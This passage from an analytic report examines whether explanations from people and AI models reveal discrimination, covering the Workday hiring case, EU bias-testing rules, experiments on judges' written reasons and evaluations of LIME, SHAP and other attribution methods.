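The bias tests were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for them and used the results to give legal advice. Favro, in *AI Governance*, notes that the judge thought the tests had "probative value" but still protected them. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. If companies do this, more testing may take place without outsiders learning anything from it.

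The judge did order Workday to hand over the demographic reports it files with the government on its own workforce, because Workday hires with the same tools. These reports cover one employer, while the proposed lawsuit covers hundreds.

Workday has since used the missing data in its defence. On 10 November 2026 it asked the court not to let the applicants sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the claimants' expert had not analysed age, because the data they obtained did not include ages. Workday also argued that applicants reported the same rejections and silences whether or not employers had switched on a disputed feature (112 had and nearly 500 had not). This comparison is weak evidence, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, whichever features the employers used. Comparing all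 applicants would be much more informative, but it would require the data that the claimants could not get. The court will hear the dispute on 9 March 2027.

Outsiders without access can sometimes run tests by sending invented applications, as Kline and colleagues did, but this tests the software and the employer's staff together. Legislators can also require testing. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish selection rates by sex and race. The rule does not cover age, which is central to the Workday case.

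European companies face a different obstacle, because data protection law generally forbids them to process information about religion, ethnic origin or health without a specific legal ground. A bank that therefore records nobody's religion cannot count how many Muslims it refuses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the EU's AI Act to make testing easier. It added *Article 4a*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which lets providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" process such data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

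The AI Act already gave these providers a similar permission. The amendment extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as banks and employers, and to the makers and users of other AI systems. In January, according to National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" condition and strong safeguards. Their caution is understandable, since a bank testing for bias might compile a list of its customers' religions, which could do great harm if someone stole or misused it.

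Article 4a allows companies to use the data but does not require them to test for bias. The AI Act's separate duty to examine training data for bias will not apply to hiring and credit-scoring systems until 2 December 2027. The article also does not entitle a rejected applicant to the data or the results, so a European in Karim's position would still depend on the bank or a regulator to test.

### What the rejected applicant learns

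Even a well-run test may be of little use to an individual. In the study by Kline and colleagues, employers did not contact 77 of every 100 applicants with Black names. Assuming a Black name never helped an applicant, about two of those 77 would have been contacted if they had had a white name. The study is good evidence that employers discriminated, but a Black applicant who received no reply could not tell from it whether race was the cause.

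Huang and Grote treat this as a difference between two purposes, justification and contestability. Justification concerns the use of a model on everyone. They assign this work to experts, who test the model and assure the public that it meets proper standards. Contestability concerns a single decision. The person affected needs enough information to demand that the decider revoke it. A bank could justify its model overall and still leave Karim unable to contest its decision to refuse her.

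They propose to let people query the model a limited number of times. Karim could remove the line about the mosque, then restore it and change her postcode, and see whether either change led to an approval. This would answer two objections, because she knows things about her own application that an outside auditor might not think to vary, and the result would be about her.

She would need assurance that the bank was running the same version of the model that refused her, and the bank would worry that applicants might use the queries to learn how to game the model. Limiting queries reduces that risk but leaves more combinations untested. Huang and Grote also warn that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If the bank had recorded Karim's monthly debt payments as $1,520 when they were $1,250, changing her religion in a query would not reveal the mistake, but a letter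 stating the figure would.

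## The view that machines need only match human reasons, and how human reasons perform

If a loan officer had refused Nadia Karim, she would have received much the same letter, and few people would have asked whether it described how the officer actually decided. Some philosophers think we should therefore demand no more of a machine. They argue that people explain themselves no better than machines do, and that we accept people's reasons anyway.

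### The equal opacity argument

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan made the case in a 2018 article, "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?" Their argument has four steps:

1. People often do not know what caused their decisions, especially when hunches and personal impressions played a large part. They supply reasons afterwards, and some of those reasons are wrong.
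2. We treat such reasons as good enough when they come from judges, doctors and employers.
3. A program's explanation tool also supplies reasons afterwards and gets some of them wrong, but there is no ground for thinking that it does worse than people.
4. It is therefore a double standard to demand a complete and accurate causal account from a program when nobody demands one from a person.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument and disputes it. Zerilli's later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, turns the third step into a test of whether a program's explanations let people predict its outputs at least as well as human explanations let them predict human decisions. The philosopher Cameron Buckner similarly argues that a fair assessment would rate people and neural networks about equally transparent.

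The second step is doubtful where someone suspects bias. American courts do not take an employer's word for why it rejected a Black applicant, and economists send out matched applications because they do not trust employers' accounts. People who learn that human reasons are unreliable might also decide to demand more of humans rather than less of machines. And it is reasonable to hold a lender's program to a higher standard than a loan officer, because the program may decide every application the lender receives and the lender can rerun it.

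So the argument is a good reply to anyone who wants a complete causal account of each decision, but it does not show that reasons as good as a human's are good enough for finding bias. That depends on how good human reasons are, which psychologists have been testing since the 1970s.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a survey in which they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all said no.

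Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by applying a common theory of why people choose things, rather than by observing what caused the choice. In several experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. If this is right, a loan officer who explains a refusal is drawing on a theory of why loan officers refuse people, which includes debt but not religion.

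Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the position effect appeared only when the researchers compared many shoppers, so a shopper who had made one choice could hardly have noticed it. The objection is fair, but a loan officer who has never compared her refusals by religion could hardly notice a religious bias in them either.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps when they happened. The figure rose to at most 26% when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The rest explained a choice they had not made, and a few praised details, such as earrings,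 that only the substituted face had.

The researchers also compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices, and found almost no difference in how specific, emotional or certain the two sets were. This suggests that a rationalisation may be hard to recognise even when read carefully. However, choosing a face is a quick judgement with little at stake, and a loan officer would surely notice if someone turned her refusal into an approval.

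### Criteria that change with the candidate

Other experimenters studied decisions for which the participants did have relevant grounds. Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley (2004) asked male students to choose between two applicants for a management job in construction, one with more education and the other with more experience. When the students did not know the applicants' sex, 76% chose the better-educated one. The share was 75% when the better-educated applicant was a man, but only 43% when that applicant was a woman. Half of the students named education as the most important criterion when the man had more of it, and about a fifth did when the woman had more.

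Of every 100 students who saw a better-educated woman, 57 chose the man instead. About 24 would probably have preferred the experienced applicant anyway, since 24 in 100 did when students did not know the applicants' sex. The other 33 or so seem to have rejected her because she was a woman. All 57 could cite the man's experience, which was real and relevant to the job.

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) found the same flexibility when they asked people to assess candidates for police chief. Participants rated being streetwise as more important when the male candidate was streetwise, and formal education as more important when he was the educated one. For a post as professor of women's studies, they shifted the criteria in favour of women. In a further experiment, the bias disappeared among participants who had to rate the importance of the criteria before they learned anything about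 the applicant.

Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton (2007) studied this question in jury selection, where American lawyers may remove some jurors without giving a reason, but not because of race. They asked about 200 college students, law students and practising lawyers to act as the prosecutor of a Black defendant and remove one of two possible jurors. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was sceptical of statistics. When photographs showed the journalist as Black and the sceptic as white, 77% removed the journalist. When the researchers swapped the photographs, 53% did. Very few participants mentioned race when explaining their choice. They cited the journalist's articles or the other man's scepticism, depending on whom they had removed.

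In the main comparisons each participant made only one decision, so nobody contradicted a reason they had given earlier. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared participants who had seen different versions. Someone reading a single explanation would have seen a relevant reason that was true of the candidate, and no sign of bias.

### Whether people live up to their reasons

Peters accepts that people often misreport why they decided something, but thinks the equal opacity argument leaves out what they do afterwards. Like Schauer, Peters holds that stating a reason creates a commitment, and adds that people usually act on it, partly because others will criticize them if they don't. A reason that misdescribes the original decision may therefore come to describe later ones accurately. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping.

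Peters gives an example in which age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated in police records. A program predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but its explanation tool reports that it used age. The tool will predict many of the program's outputs correctly because of the correlation, but it will stay wrong about the cause until a programmer notices. A human official who gave the same false explanation might start paying attention to age.

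Some experiments support this. When Johansson's group showed participants the same faces again, the participants tended to choose the ones they had been tricked into defending. In another study, members of the same group asked people to rate a policy statement and then misled some of them about which side they had taken. Many didn't notice and defended the opposite view. Peters reports that this change in view was still present a week later, especially in people who had given reasons for it.

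These results help Karim less than they help the next applicant. Suppose a loan officer refuses Karim out of dislike for Muslims, writes that a debt ratio of 38% is too high, and then refuses everyone else with that ratio. Her letters are now accurate, except for the one she sent to Karim. People in the experiments also adopted preferences that an experimenter had planted, so committing to a stated reason can turn a bad reason into a settled policy as easily as a good one.

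Peters also argues that people probably act consistently with their stated reasons most of the time, since others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. This is weak evidence when the people affected cannot compare decisions, as with Joseph Mensah and the parcel company. Peters says the reply is strongest in fields such as medicine and law, where colleagues check one another's work. Another philosopher, Jocelyn Maclure, puts more weight on institutions, and argues that judicial norms and social checks can make up for the failings of individual minds.

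Peters claims only that human reasons are sometimes more transparent than a machine's, and knew of no experiment that had compared how well the two predict later decisions. People learn from childhood that those who give reasons will try to stick to them, so they may trust a program's reasons on the same assumption, even though the program has made no such commitment.

### A model that reads its own reasons

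Peters was writing about explanation tools that are separate from the program they explain and cannot change what it does. A language model is different because everything it writes becomes part of the text from which it produces its next words. If a model writes that a debt ratio above 36% is too high, and then assesses a second application in the same conversation, that sentence can affect the second decision.

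But the effect normally lasts only as long as the conversation. When the bank starts a new one for the next applicant, the model is unchanged and no longer has the earlier rationale. The bank could save the model's reasons and supply them with each new application, or train the model on them. The reasons would then constrain later decisions, but only because the bank had arranged it. Peters sets aside such combinations of people and programs, but they may be the best way to get something like a commitment from a machine.

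Requiring reasons might still improve the decision itself, as people hope it does with judges. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Requiring reasons had little effect on the models, in contrast to the people. This may be because the models, when told to follow the law, already ignored almost everything else, which left little for the reasons to change. These models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

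### What judges leave out

Judges have far more practice at giving reasons than students do, and they know that lawyers will read their reasons. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and whether the convicted man came across as sympathetic, which had no legal relevance. Law professors expected the precedent to matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent.

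The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, the law and policy, but not the defendant's character. Yet the defendant's character had a large effect on their decisions, while the precedent had no visible effect. With only 31 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the precedent.

*Judge AI* (2026) repeats the experiment with a GPT model from OpenAI. The precedent affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, and the model cited precedent and statute in its reasons more often than the judges did. Neither the model nor the judges wrote that sympathy had influenced them, though it apparently had influenced the judges. A reader could not have detected this difference from the written reasons.

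People also leave respectable factors out of their reasons. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) reports an experiment with serving judges in which precedent seemed to influence their decisions but rarely appeared in their reasons. Judges' opinions contain what the rules allow, so an omission may reflect the rules rather than a wish to hide something improper.

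Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, asked what judges write instead. They first confirmed, again with serving Chinese judges, that legally irrelevant facts could sway decisions, and then showed that judges used a range of legal techniques to justify the result. The law usually leaves room for this because a judge may have to decide what a vague term covers, whether a witness is believable, or how much force was reasonable, and an honest judge could often decide any of these either way. The legal argument in a biased opinion can therefore be sound, in which case checking it will not expose the bias.

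### Writing the reasons first

The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict, too late for the writing to change it. Many judges say that writing can change the result if it comes early enough. They describe starting an opinion, finding that the result they had in mind "won't write", and switching to another.

Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), tested this on 145 serving judges attending courses in Zhejiang province. In the test case, three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them to get her money back and hit the motorcycle, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence or manslaughter, and choose a sentence.

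Half of the judges also read that the woman was a government official, that the stolen 80,360 yuan was a bribe she had solicited that day, and that she would face a separate trial for it. None of this was relevant to self-defence, but it gave the judges a reason to dislike her. Liu also had some judges decide straight away, and required others either to write their reasons first or to wait a minute before the decision page opened.

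| Procedure | Average sentence, no bribe mentioned | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide straight away | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Judges who decided straight away gave the corrupt official nearly three times the sentence. Writing reasons first removed about three quarters of the gap, and so did waiting a minute.

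Liu also tested whether writing made judges ignore relevant facts. The same judges sentenced a man who had stolen 23,172 yuan from his co-workers after going three months without pay. Some of them read that he had recently served a prison term for another theft, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. These judges gave sentences about a year longer under all three procedures, so writing and waiting seemed to reduce only the influence of the irrelevant fact.

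However, only 51 judges decided the robbery case straight away, split between its two versions. The reduction in the gap was significant only at the 10% level for writing, and narrowly missed that level for waiting. The results for verdicts were also less consistent than those for sentences. Among judges who decided straight away, the conviction rate was 15 percentage points higher when they knew about the bribe, and after a minute's wait the difference was still 14 points. The experiment gives good reason to expect that writing first helps, but a larger one could easily produce a different estimate of how much.

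It is also uncertain how writing reasons helps. Judges who wrote first were less confident in their decisions (64%, against 72% for those who decided straight away), which fits the idea that they had begun to doubt their first reaction. In the theft case, where there was no improper reaction to doubt, writing did not lower their confidence. But waiting a minute worked about as well as writing, so the benefit may come mostly from slowing down, not from the reasons themselves.

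Separate experiments in the dissertation, with 184 judges, produced similar results. In one, every judge wrote reasons and only the order varied. The case concerned a poor man who injured someone while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle. Judges who wrote their reasons before the verdict ordered him to pay about 183,000 yuan on average, closer to the full compensation the law required, while those who gave the verdict first ordered about 138,000. In another experiment, making judges define a difficult, unrelated legal term before they decided also moved their decisions away from their first sympathies.

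Telling judges that law students would discuss their decisions made no detectable difference. Defenders of reason-giving often assume that an audience keeps decision-makers honest. This result doesn't support that assumption, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because the students would not have known who the judges were and only about 50 judges took part.

The journal version of *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) includes an experiment in which judges delegate the writing of reasons, as many do to their law clerks. Delegation reinforced the bias. One plausible explanation is that judges who leave the argument to someone else never try to write it and find that they can't.

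### Reasons and the pull of the rule

Reducing the influence of an irrelevant dislike is clearly an improvement, but it is less clear that the motorcyclist's judges improved by showing him less mercy. The same habit of mind may be behind both results. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, ran four experiments on "hard cases", in which the formal rule conflicts with a fair outcome. Judges who had to justify their decisions in writing tended to stay closer to the formal rule and give less weight to fairness in the particular case, according to *Judicial Decision Making*, Bar-Ilan University's summary of Katz's research.

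Whether this reduces bias depends on the rule. If a manager at the parcel company is inclined to overlook the five-year requirement for white applicants only, having to write reasons may stop her, which would help Mensah. But if the requirement itself excludes more Black applicants and has little to do with running a depot, a manager who writes careful reasons may apply it more strictly. The gap between the groups would then grow, even though her prejudices had less influence.

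Outside the laboratory, *Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz, 2025) studied American officials who award government contracts. A new rule required them to give reasons for awarding certain contracts without competition, but only above a set value. The officials became substantially more likely to hold a competition for the contracts the rule covered, which was the law's purpose. There were also signs that sophisticated parties avoided the rule by arranging for contracts to fall below the threshold. The study concerns competition, not race or religion, but it is useful evidence that a duty to give reasons can change what real officials do.

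### Judges decide and a model writes

Liu's delegation experiment bears on current practice in the courts of Shenzhen, in southern China. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes how a judge there reaches an initial decision, a language model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect this sequence to last however good the models become, because judges will remain responsible for the decisions.

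The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court built the system in 2024, and it now covers 85 procedures, from filing a case to drafting documents. According to the court's own figures, reported in AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026), judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, about three every working day and 249 more than the year before. These figures measure speed, not the quality of the judgments.

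By March 2026 the programme was running in 23 courts across 11 provinces. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reported in the spring that dozens more cities would adopt it. In April the Shenzhen court and two research institutes published guidelines that keep AI as an auxiliary tool and bar it from issuing rulings or final decisions.

The Shenzhen system may make judges more biased, but this is an inference. The system resembles the delegation in Liu's experiment because the judge decides the result but does not draft the argument. Liu and Li argue on similar grounds that the procedure may amplify bias by reinforcing what judges already believe, but their experiment with judges gave mixed evidence. Shenzhen's judges also have to revise the draft, and a judge who reads it critically may have some of the second thoughts that writing it would have prompted.

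A law clerk asked to justify a given result, however, can tell the judge that the argument does not work. A language model will nearly always produce something fluent, so a judge who uses one may lose that warning. The model is also given the result and the case file but not the judge's actual motives. If the judge was influenced by dislike of the defendant, the model could write an entirely proper opinion without anyone having tried to hide that dislike.

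The guidelines address a different danger, that judges will let the machine decide. University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), an essay on AI in Chinese criminal cases, recommends for the same reason that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. This is a sensible way to keep judges from copying the machine, but it preserves the order that worries Liu and Li, in which the judge decides before any reasons exist. A court could guard against both dangers by having judges write a few sentences of their own reasons before they decide or see a draft. That would reduce the time saved, which is the system's main attraction.

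### Reducing bias and revealing it

The experiments on judges measured two things that people often confuse. Liu measured whether writing reasons changes the decision, and found that it probably reduces the effect of an irrelevant dislike. Spamann and Klöhn examined whether the reasons reveal such an effect to a reader, and found that they did not. Writing reasons could therefore reduce bias in a court without revealing the bias that remains.

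Suppose that 10% of a court's decisions are biased when judges decide straight away and 4% are biased when they write their reasons first, and that the reasons never mention the bias. Someone who knows that the court makes its judges write first should put the chance of bias in any one case at 4%, both before and after reading the judgment. Writing first protects defendants by making bias less likely, but readers learn nothing more about bias from the written reasons.

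Liu suggests that jurors should write down their reasons before they discuss a case, and that nobody else should ever read those reasons. If writing reasons down helps by making people think again, keeping them secret should do no harm.

The equal opacity argument therefore supports less than it seems to. If a bank's program writes letters as good as a loan officer's, it reveals bias as well as the officer does, but officers do this badly. Matching her letters also does not mean the program gets whatever benefit she may gain from having to write the letter before she decides.

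## Whether feature-based explanations show that a model discriminates

A feature attribution tool computes each input's contribution from the model's own outputs, so it doesn't rely on anyone's honesty. If a model had refused Nadia Karim, her bank could send her a list with one number for her income, one for her debts and perhaps one for the line about the mosque. How much the list reveals about whether the model discriminated depends on how the tool produces the numbers, even though the list looks like direct evidence.

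### How LIME and SHAP divide the credit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME as a way to explain any model without looking inside it. The tool makes many altered copies of one case, for instance by removing details from Karim's application, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to the copies that most resemble the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

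Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*),

where *f*(*z*) is the original model's output for copy *z*, π(*z*) is how closely that copy resembles the real case, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. The weights in *g* are the explanation. They hold only near one case, which also limits their use to someone contesting a decision.

The complexity penalty usually caps the number of inputs in an explanation. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed six words per explanation. A cap of six leaves out the seventh-ranked input, whatever it is.

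SHAP has no such cap. It uses the rule that split the taxi fare between Alice and Bob, which comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models. For a model with *n* inputs, the credit for input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output for people who share Karim's values on the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

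Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debts. The average score is 60 among all applicants, 56 among those with Karim's income and 50 among those with her debts. Karim, who has both, scores 44. If the tool adds income first, income takes off 4 points and debts then take off 12. If it adds debts first, debts take off 10 and income then takes off 6. Averaging the two orders gives −5 for income and −11 for debts, which together account for the 16-point gap between Karim and the average applicant. With 20 inputs, there are 524,288 sets of other inputs to consider for each one, so in practice the software uses a sample.

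Lundberg and Lee proved that only this rule meets all three of these conditions: the credits add up to the model's output, an absent input gets no credit, and an input never loses credit when its effect on the model grows. These conditions are sensible for sharing credit, but none concerns discrimination.

A small contribution can still decide a case. Suppose the bank approves scores of 45 or more, and a fuller calculation for Karim gives −11 for debts, −3 for income and −2 for the line about the mosque. Without the line about the mosque, she would have scored about 46 and got the loan, but a reader would probably blame her debts because they are at the top of the list.

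### A penalty for a postcode

Attribution is worse at revealing discrimination through proxies. A lender's model might award points for income and subtract 3 points from anyone who lives in a flagged postcode, without using race as an input. If 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in one, Black applicants lose 2.4 points on average and white applicants lose 0.6. The postcode penalty creates a gap of 1.8 points between the groups even if their incomes are identical.

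The attribution for race is zero because race is not an input to the model. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, SHAP usually calculates each input's attribution by multiplying its weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the two groups are the same size, half of all applicants live in the flagged postcode, so its residents get −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5 points for postcode and everyone else gets +1.5. A Black resident and a white resident with the same income get identical explanations, which are faithful to the model but don't show the gap.

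Someone who knows each applicant's race can find the gap by averaging the attributions within each group. The mean attribution for postcode is −0.9 among Black applicants and +0.9 among white applicants, a difference of 1.8. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a doctoral thesis, develops a fairness measure from attributions, meant to capture how all the inputs relate to the protected attribute. An auditor with this data could also find the gap without any explanation, by comparing the groups' average scores. The attributions also show that the gap comes from postcode and not income, which a lender needs to know to fix the model.

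The link between postcode and race has to come from outside the explanation. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves that if the background knowledge supplied with an explanation does not mention the protected attribute, the method cannot identify any input as a proxy for it. Most people know that postcodes track race, but other proxies are harder to recognise. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender even though no single page would. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls such a combination a complex proxy. A model that used one might give each of fifty web pages a tiny attribution, and a reader would have no reason to suspect any of them.

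### When inputs are correlated

Attribution can also go wrong when race is an input. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as an average over people who share the applicant's known values, so it reflects any correlation between inputs. Because that average is hard to compute, software often treats the inputs as independent, which can give a different answer.

Suppose a second lender's model subtracts the 3 points for being Black and ignores postcode, in the same population as before. The average deduction is 1.5 points. For a Black applicant from the flagged postcode, if the tool adds race first, the expected deduction rises from 1.5 to 3, and adding postcode then changes nothing. If it adds postcode first, the expected deduction rises to 2.4, because 80% of the people who live there are Black, and adding race then raises it by only 0.6. Averaging the two orders gives −1.05 for race and −0.45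 for postcode, so the tool attributes 30% of her above-average deduction to postcode, even though the model deducts points only for race.

The table gives the results for this applicant under both models, assuming that the auditor includes race in the calculation each time.

| What the model penalises | Race (correlation counted) | Postcode (correlation counted) | Race (independence assumed) | Postcode (independence assumed) |
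|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −1.05 | −0.45 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Postcode | −0.45 | −1.05 | 0 | −1.5 |

The version that assumes independence correctly identifies which input each model uses. The version that counts correlation attributes part of the decision to race even when the model never uses it. This could alert an auditor to a proxy, but it could also lead to a false accusation of direct discrimination, so an auditor needs to know which version produced the numbers. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, uses the term "correlation laundering" for cases in which an explanation attributes a protected attribute's influence to its proxies, so that the discrimination looks like the effect of neutral inputs.

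If ZIP code and income are strongly correlated and predict repayment about equally well, a model can rely on either, and chance during training may determine which. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such conditions a SHAP audit of a single model will flag the proxy, here ZIP code, about half the time. In its example, ZIP code is a model's third most important input, but retraining on the same data with a different random starting point could move ZIP code to eighth place and income to third.

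The paper recommends training many models and combining their attributions. This is good advice for a developer who wants to know which features models trained on the data tend to use. It is less helpful to Karim, because only one of those models produced her refusal. If that model relied on postcode, she has a complaint even if most of the others relied on income.

### Cues that attribution exposed

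Attribution had some early successes. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the program was right only 57% of the time.

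The researchers who developed LIME trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The program learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who looked at its answers, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the background, 25 mentioned it. The number who trusted the program fell from 10 to 3.

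These demonstrations helped persuade researchers that attribution could reveal a model's hidden faults. But snow is easy to see, and the researchers knew to look for it because they had put it there themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a false cue in one category each time: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They also trained models that did not rely on these cues, and compared the explanations for the two kinds of model.

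The four attribution methods tested highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and supplied images that contained it, but gave no reliable warning when the researchers supplied only images without it, as someone who had never thought of the tag might. None of the methods dependably revealed the blur.

The methods also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored each explanation by its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. On the hand X-rays, the simplest method scored 0.65 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the model that ignored it, so an auditor who saw a highlighted tag would have struggled to tell which model had produced it.

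They then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about possible false cues, participants did not clearly reject the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. Even after a warning, only those who used a method that measures a model's reliance on a concept the user names in advance clearly rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

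Adebayo and colleagues tested image models, and they did not test LIME or SHAP. A loan application may have only 20 inputs, so anyone can read the whole list and notice an input that refers to a mosque. Their finding applies better to proxies, because the reader can see the input but may not realise what it stands for.

### Sixteen methods and the words for groups

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested directly whether attributions detect social bias. They used language models that classify online comments as toxic or not, and chose comments that mention a race, gender or religion without slurs. They measured bias with a paired test, replacing the words for one group with those for another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and recording how much the model's probability changed. They then used 16 variants of attribution to score how much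 the same prediction depended on the group words. If attribution detects bias, the swap should have the most effect on the comments with the highest scores.

The table gives some of their results for race on BERT, an older, fairly small model, and Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores tracked the effect of the swap perfectly, and 0 would mean that they did not track it at all. The faithfulness score measures how much the prediction weakens when the researchers mask the words that an explanation ranks highest.

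| Method | Faithfulness score, BERT | Correlation with bias, BERT | Correlation with bias, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, by size | 4.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, by average | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

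Occlusion hides one word at a time and measures how the output changes. Attention scores come from the weights that the network assigns to words as it processes them. Gradient methods estimate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. This gives many estimates for each word, which the researchers combined either by overall size or by averaging. Averaging performed very badly, possibly because positive and negative values cancel out. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate SHAP values, also performed poorly on BERT and was close to useless on Qwen3-4B.

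Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods detect biased predictions effectively. That is fair for BERT, although even a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. For Qwen3-4B, the best correlation is 0.32, which explains only about a tenth of the variation. The method can still help an auditor decide which predictions to examine. When the researchers split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions into halves by gradient score, swapping the group words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower.

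Asking the model about stereotypes worked much worse. When asked whether they had influenced its answers, Qwen3-4B replied yes for only 86 of the 4,000, and the swap had less effect on those 86 than on the rest.

The explanations were less useful for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary versions of each model with versions that developers had tried to make less biased, seven for a model like BERT and four for one like Qwen3-4B. They ranked the versions by how much weight the explanations gave to group words in a sample of comments, then checked this ranking against their measured bias on other comments. No explanation method consistently ranked the versions as well as swapping the group words in the same sample, which often takes less computing. For Qwen3-4B, swapping put all the versions in the right order.

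However, neither the swaps nor the explanations did better than chance at predicting which versions would have the largest differences between groups in their error rates. This fits the earlier distinction between a paired test and a count of outcomes, because swapping a word can barely change a model's output even when the model makes more mistakes about one group's comments.

Developers can also use attributions in training, by penalising a model for relying on group words. This reduced several kinds of bias, usually with little loss of accuracy. After such training, occlusion still detected much of the remaining bias, but attention scores became considerably worse at detecting it, especially when the training had used attention scores. An auditor should therefore avoid checking a model with the attribution method its developers used to train it.

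### Whether a more faithful explanation detects more bias

Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between how faithful an explanation is and how well it detects bias. On BERT, DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network, had the best faithfulness score but a correlation with bias of 0.40. Attention had a much lower faithfulness score but a correlation of 0.62. The two versions of occlusion differ only in whether the numbers have plus and minus signs. Dropping the signs cut the faithfulness score from 13.16 to 0.79 but slightly improved the detection of bias.

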